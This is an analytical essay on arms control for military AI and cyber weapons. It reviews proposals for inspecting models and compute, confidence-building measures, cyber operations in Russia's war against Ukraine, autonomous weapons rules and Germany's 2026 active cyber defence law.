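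Retraining a clean copy is unrealistic for the largest models, because it would mean repeating the company's whole training run and persuading the company to hand over its data. Inspectors could instead check the extra training and standing instructions that the contractor adds for military use. This takes less work, but it misses anything the model could already do. Limits on the model's behaviour and on the effector remain more practical, since inspectors can test the complete weapon system without knowing where the model came from. But they would need many more tests, because an operator can phrase the same request in countless ways.

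Systems that keep learning in use pose a different problem, because an inspection covers only the model as it was that day, and every update creates a new one. A treaty could require armies to freeze the parameters of models in the field so that inspectors could later compare fingerprints, but armies that face new camouflage and new drones every few weeks would probably refuse. They could instead log each update, as Liu and Sharma propose, and inspectors could repeat their tests after a certain number of updates. Between visits, however, the army would still be using a model that nobody outside it had tested.

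### Verifying AI through computing power

Most current proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to account for all large-scale computing, first by checking that states have declared their uses accurately, and then by checking for undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent ways to do this: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure values such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Several of these technologies don't exist yet.

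*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world, so that the two sides don't have to trust each other's chips. In the meantime, inspectors can visit, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as feasible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

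Counting chips has an advantage over all of Reinhold's checks on software because a state can't copy a chip. But Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals and estimated how small a hidden site could be before the usual signs disappear. They look at power and cooling, as Reinhold and Reuter do for cyber facilities. The sizes below are numbers of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip.

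| Size of site | Power | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | about 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 chips | about 1 MW | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 chips | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites find most of the largest sites if nobody is hiding them. If sites are actively concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A model that recognises tanks could be trained on far fewer chips.

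Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring computing power only in military AI, because they expect it to track danger more closely there than in civilian AI. They present this as a hypothesis to test. The tank example counts against it, because training a system to obey the rule about people takes at least as much computing power as training it to ignore the rule. Computing power is a reasonable measure for the largest general-purpose models, which are too expensive to retrain as Reinhold proposes. For small targeting systems, inspectors would still need something like the component scheme.

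### Exchanging information

Some confidence-building measures include inspections of military sites, but states could start by only exchanging information. Following the four components, they could tell each other:

- which tasks they give to AI, and which they reserve for people;
- what kinds of data they train on;
- what they teach their systems to tell apart;
- how they test a system before using it;
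- which weapons the system can control.

Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks governments will not reveal much about their AI software. He works for the OSCE, which succeeded the Cold War forum that introduced confidence-building measures. The Vienna Document is the OSCE's set of rules for military transparency. He would extend its methods to AI by having states exchange military plans, budgets and doctrines, report accidents involving AI, and show each other new AI-equipped vehicles and aircraft without revealing the code. If a drone strayed across a border because its navigation failed, a quick explanation through an existing contact point could stop the neighbour from treating it as an attack.

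Miotto's proposal requires less of governments than Reinhold's and is more likely to be adopted, at least among states that already cooperate. The OSCE adopted sixteen voluntary measures for cyberspace between 2013 and 2016. Miotto concedes that OSCE members are unlikely to add AI to the Vienna Document soon, because Russia's war against Ukraine has destroyed much of the trust this would require. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) recommends investing in an information-based oversight body, which could help put such measures into practice.

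Reinhold doesn't think information exchange alone is enough. It doesn't limit any weapons, and a rival can't tell from a declaration alone whether it is true. A government could announce that its drones never tag tanks near people, then change the model the next day. Such weak arrangements are common, though. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Even a voluntary declaration would give inspectors a specific claim to test if states later agreed to let them in.

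## AI in current weapons and wars, and what governments should do

AI-controlled cyber weapons are harder to inspect than AI-guided missiles because the part that does the damage is also software, so inspectors have no physical weapon to use as their easiest starting point. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons*, a revision of their 2022 chapter, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) expect states to combine AI with cyber weapons. Developers need much the same skills for both. Advanced malware is often modular, so they can add an AI component without rebuilding the rest, and they can test it cheaply on a simulated network.

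### AI in cyber weapons

Network defence is already partly automatic, because an attack can unfold faster than staff can respond. Reinhold and Reuter expect AI to take over more of these decisions, until one program attacks and another blocks it with no person involved. They are more worried about automated attacks. Their early example is MONSTERMIND, a US National Security Agency project that Edward Snowden exposed. They say it involved automatically infecting possible targets. A program that strikes back at whatever computer an attack came through could easily hit a hijacked machine in a neutral country.

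Explainable AI would not help much here. If the system has to react within seconds, nobody has time to read an explanation before it acts, and an explanation afterwards comes too late to stop the attack. Explanations could still matter in a crisis. Reinhold and Reuter fear that a government on the brink of war might be unable to tell its rival why its own software had just acted.

AI could also make attribution harder. If investigators use a trained model to identify who wrote a piece of malware, an attacker who steals the model or the data behind it can privately test the malware and adjust it until the model attributes it to someone else. Such models can also help investigators, because hacking groups reuse code and habits, and AI is good at finding resemblances that an exact search would miss. Reinhold and Reuter think it could detect similarities that attackers don't know they are leaving.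 This should work best against large military units that develop their own tools over years, and less well against groups that buy theirs.

Reinhold and Reuter expected AI mainly to sort data and speed up reactions, and did not discuss AI that finds vulnerabilities. By late 2026 AI systems could find unknown flaws in widely used software with little human help. Germany's interior ministry believes that AI also lets criminals attack "faster, more precisely and more professionally" (Euronews, 2026).

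If software makers search their own products with AI, the flaws that states secretly stockpile should become useless sooner, but states can also use AI to replace them more easily. States using similar AI systems will probably find many of the same flaws, so ExTRUST, the system for comparing stockpiles in secret, would produce more matches. States would also have to run it more often, because a match matters little if a state can replace the flaw within days.

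### AI as an aid to cyber arms control

AI's ability to spot similarities could also help inspectors. Reinhold and Reuter suggest using it to track the spread of cyber weapons by looking for altered copies of known attack code, and to search for anomalies in the information that states exchange as a confidence-building measure.

Their boldest idea is for inspectors to feed a program into a trained AI model that outputs only whether the program is a weapon, so the inspected state would not have to reveal the code to anyone. A cryptographic fingerprint would show whether someone had altered the model. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because they need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design.

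The fingerprint proves that the model is unchanged, but the model could still be wrong. Because a sealed model is fixed, a state with a copy could also rewrite its malware until the model no longer flagged it, a trick that Reinhold and Reuter describe for attribution. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but governments would then have to trust a model they could not examine. They would also need to agree on what a cyber weapon is before anyone could train the model.

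### Cyber operations in Russia's war against Ukraine

Before 2022, some experts expected cyberwar to be mostly spying, much as in peacetime. Others expected cyberattacks to replace much of the fighting on the ground. In a 2023 article, Reinhold and Reuter compared these expectations with public information about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Russia's cyber operations were most effective at the start of the war. Attackers flooded Ukrainian government websites with traffic, which takes little skill. They also used manipulated software to disable terminals of the KA-SAT satellite network, which Reinhold and Reuter think took months of preparation. The attack severely limited the Ukrainian army's communications until the American satellite service Starlink provided a replacement. It also damaged terminals outside Ukraine, and Reinhold and Reuter conclude that the planners must have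 known this would happen.

The massive cyberwar that some had predicted did not follow. Reinhold and Reuter's main explanation is that Russia expected a quick victory and prepared few operations beyond the first days. Once the war dragged on, missile strikes were easier to plan than malware attacks, and foreign specialists were helping Ukraine secure its networks. Russian troops themselves reportedly relied on Ukrainian phone networks. Releasing self-spreading malware might have affected Russian computers and would have used up valuable exploits.

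Volunteers played a larger part than almost anyone had expected. Ukraine's government called for a civilian "IT Army" and included it in its military planning. Groups such as Anonymous and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans also attacked Russian systems. Reinhold and Reuter believe this forced Russia to keep specialists defending its own networks. They admit that individual attacks are hard to attribute to these groups, so the size of the effect is a guess.

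SWP's *Cyber Operations in Russia's War against Ukraine* (2023) agrees that cyberattacks had not produced major strategic effects in the war's first year, but it puts more weight on lasting difficulties. Malware takes time to develop, its effects are uncertain, and cyber operations move at a different pace from armies. If Russia simply planned badly, other armies can learn from its mistakes, as Reinhold and Reuter expect, but better planning will help less in future wars if the difficulties are inherent. One war can't settle which explanation is right, and successful secret operations may be missing from the public record.

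Neither account presents international rules as a major restraint on Russia. Self-interest is a more plausible restraint, because malware aimed at widely used products can also harm the attacker. Reinhold and Reuter warn that this restraint is weakening as Russia and China replace foreign hardware and software with their own.

They also expect states to break into foreign networks more often in peacetime, since an army that wants to disable a telephone system on the first day of a war has to gain access long before. The network's owner may discover the intrusion but be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing sabotage. This is another case of the security dilemma, and the owner has even less evidence of intent than a state has when its neighbour buys tanks.

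### Commercial AI and the chips it runs on

Armies also use AI to choose targets and fly drones, and much of this technology comes from companies. In *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security*, Reinhold (2026) argues that this technology reaches the battlefield before anyone has assessed its consequences. He writes for specialists in technology assessment, who study the social effects of new technologies and advise politicians on them. These specialists usually rely on long forecasts and consultations, but developers in Ukraine modify drones and test them in combat within weeks.

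Reinhold sees two main military uses of AI. It lets drones navigate, and sometimes track targets, when jamming cuts the radio link, and it sorts intelligence for commanders. He had described the same two uses a year earlier in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), a paper for an EU-backed network of think tanks in which he explained the technology and Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan explained the law. His examples include The Gospel, which Israel used to preselect targets in Gaza, and an American project that aims to cut the time from detecting a target to firing from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, which would leave a person too little time to check much of the intelligence behind a strike.

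The 2026 article may make battlefield AI look more advanced than it was. For Russia's use of drone swarms, Reinhold cites a 2025 report by Kateryna Stepanenko titled *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, though he acknowledges that some drones' ability to identify targets is rudimentary. His point about speed doesn't depend on full autonomy, because even a simple tracking function can spread through an army before anyone has studied how often it picks the wrong target.

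He proposes semiconductors as a starting point for assessment. A chip's technical properties are measurable, unlike a model's abilities, and competing manufacturers publicise their progress. Production also depends on a few companies. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, using optical parts from Carl Zeiss in Germany, and much of the manufacturing is in Taiwan. Assessors could use these bottlenecks to see which countries will be able to train large models, and where an export ban or a war would interrupt supply.

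Progress in chips is a poor guide to the small systems that matter most in Ukraine, and it can't show how a state uses its chips. Developers in Ukraine often adapt commercial drones and publicly available software. Reinhold also recommends more broadly that assessors examine source code and hardware limits, work with engineers and defence experts, and update their findings continually. He says he has no "methodological blueprint" and that his advice is not based on an empirical study. Nobody has shown that assessors working this way would keep up with the technology, and companies and armies have little reason to show them the code.

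### What twelve governments say they want

For the CNTR Monitor's *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies* (2024), Schörnig, Liska Suckau, Abdullah Korkusuz and Reinhold compared 19 security strategies from twelve countries. They sorted every technology mentioned into 18 categories with 159 subcategories.

All twelve countries mentioned computing, communications and improved conventional equipment, and eleven mentioned quantum technology. Within computing, cyber defence made up 21 percent of the entries, AI 18 percent and offensive cyber tools 16 percent. The team found the open interest in offensive tools alarming because it feeds fears of surprise attack. The countries mentioned AI often but were vague about its uses.

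South Korea covered 17 of the 18 categories and Germany only five. NATO members did not all have similar priorities. Those of the United States resembled Britain's and Spain's, but also Russia's, and were least like Germany's. Germany's low count does not show that it neglects military technology, because its strategy deals mostly with broad goals such as resilience, and governments often put details in other documents.

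The comparison measures what governments wrote in their documents, and their spending might look quite different. Countries with two or three documents also had more chances to mention a category than those with only one. The team left out China because no strategy was available in a language it could analyse. Only seven countries mentioned uncrewed systems, possibly because most of the documents came too early to reflect lessons from the war in Ukraine.

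The most useful finding for arms control is that the most popular digital technologies are dual use. A government that sees AI as the basis of both its economy and its army will resist limits on the technology itself, though it might accept limits on particular weapons. According to PEASEC, Reuter and Stefka Schmid wrote the chapter on the geopolitical race to innovate in the 2025 issue of the CNTR Monitor, which focused on AI.

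### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Much of the debate about regulating such weapons concerns how to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision to attack. Reinhold warns in the 2026 article that weapons already in use make it harder to separate human judgment from machine execution. One reason, he and Reuter write in their chapter on cyber weapons, is that people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's suggestion, and operators seldom know what data the machine learned from.

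A rule that only requires a person to press the button would therefore achieve little. Governments would also have to specify how much time and information that person needs, which conflicts with the military aim of firing within seconds. In the legal part of the EU paper, Hoffberger-Pippan addresses another gap. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, but a weapon that keeps learning may change after the review. She considers it arguable that states should ban such learning in weapons that find and attack targets on their own. Such a ban would be a clearer rule than a general demand for human control.

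The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Governments gave its expert group until 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Bruun and colleagues report that states have also set up newer forums on the risks of AI and that these continued their work in 2025. One is REAIM, a conference series on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Such meetings can set expectations quickly, but they don't bind anyone.

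### Rules for cyberspace

A UN expert group agreed in 2021 that states should protect critical infrastructure and take responsibility for harmful activity from their territory. Reinhold and Reuter support these norms but complain that nobody can enforce them and that states share no binding view of how international law applies in practice. Russia joined the consensus and invaded Ukraine the following year. In July 2025 UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum for these talks, but the forum doesn't solve the problem of enforcement.

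Reinhold and Reuter think an appeal to self-interest has the best chance of bringing Russia and China into negotiations, because every government needs its own networks to work. They recognise that the two countries' move towards domestic technology weakens this argument.

For military cyber forces, they recommend that states exchange information and commit unilaterally to restraint. The Ukraine article adds the less familiar suggestion that governments examine how to set up contact points with volunteer hacking groups before a conflict. A phone line between two defence ministries is of little use if the attack came from a group that neither controls. But a government that talks to such a group may appear to direct it, and the volunteers risk being treated as combatants.

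The "Cyberpeace" campaign that Reinhold once led goes further, calling for purely defensive cyber forces, a duty to disclose vulnerabilities, and a ban on answering cyberattacks with conventional weapons. The campaign justifies the ban by claiming that nobody can identify the source of a cyberattack, which is too strong because attribution is now routine.

Export controls mainly affect companies. The 2013 Wassenaar rule on intrusion software, for example, covers surveillance tools that firms sell to foreign police and intelligence services. Reinhold and Reuter ask whether states could extend such controls to the training data for military AI. Such controls might slow the sale of specialised collections, such as labelled battlefield images, but anyone who obtained a copy could pass it on. Licence requirements work best when buyers depend on the seller for updates and support, as customers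 for surveillance software often do.

### Germany's "active cyber defence"

A hack-back is a counterattack on an attacker's computer systems. In the 2023 article on Ukraine, Reinhold and Reuter call it "not very effective" against an attack already under way. They warn that a state that wants this option will have to break into a likely enemy's systems in advance and stockpile unreported vulnerabilities. This would leave everyone who uses the same software less secure, even though the policy is meant as defence.

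Germany has since moved the other way. In May, *“Active cyber defence” for Germany* (2026) described government plans for powers to redirect data traffic and prohibit the operation of dangerous IT systems. The Federal Criminal Police Office would also be able to disrupt or destroy attackers' systems, according to heise's *Permission for Hackback*. The Bundestag passed the bill on 12 November 2026, the date announced in Hausding's *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), with the votes of the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats (*Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, approved it that month (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026).

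The government's case for the new law starts with the damage from serious cybercrime and attacks on companies, public agencies and infrastructure, which the interior ministry put at more than €200 billion in 2025, Euronews reported. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt rejects the word "hack-back". In *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), he told the Bundestag that this would mean answering an attack on German hospitals with a revenge strike on the attacker's power supply. Under the new law, Germany would disable only the systems used for the attack.

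This limit makes escalation less likely. But an operation to destroy an attacker's server is still a hack-back in the ordinary sense, and the limit is hard to apply when the server is a hijacked computer in another country. If that computer also runs a clinic's appointment system, German police could harm patients unconnected to the attack. Researchers at the Bundestag (2026) examined such cross-border measures under the German constitution's ban on acts that disturb the peace between nations.

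In 2025, Mikhail Polianskii, one of Reinhold's colleagues at PRIF, opposed risky hack-backs but wanted the law to allow brief intrusions to stop an attack or secure evidence, under strict limits and parliamentary oversight. He points out that Russian groups attack Germany much more often than the Baltic states, which invest more in cyber defence relative to their economies. Deterrence may explain this, but Germany is also a larger and richer target. Because such intrusions usually take several weeks to prepare, Polianskii concludes that Germany should gain access to attackers' networks early, which is the peacetime intrusion that Reinhold and Reuter fear.

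Sven Herpig, who has written with Reinhold about attribution, criticised the draft law for expanding government powers without fixing fragmented responsibilities, weak coordination or a lack of transparency. He also thought it gave too little attention to resilience. His think tank, interface, reported plans for similar powers for Germany's foreign intelligence service, where outsiders would find it harder to tell stopping an attack from preparing one.

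The war in Ukraine supports the argument for resilience. Reinhold and Reuter found that Ukraine recovered from the first attacks partly because it had many small internet providers and spare connections, and because foreign companies helped quickly. In rural Germany, small and medium-sized firms often run critical infrastructure and may lack the money or staff to secure it. Better protection for these firms would defend against both criminals and foreign states, and nobody would need to identify the attacker first. It would also give other governments no reason to fear German intrusions. The new powers, by contrast, will need strict public limits if Germany wants to keep asking other governments for restraint.
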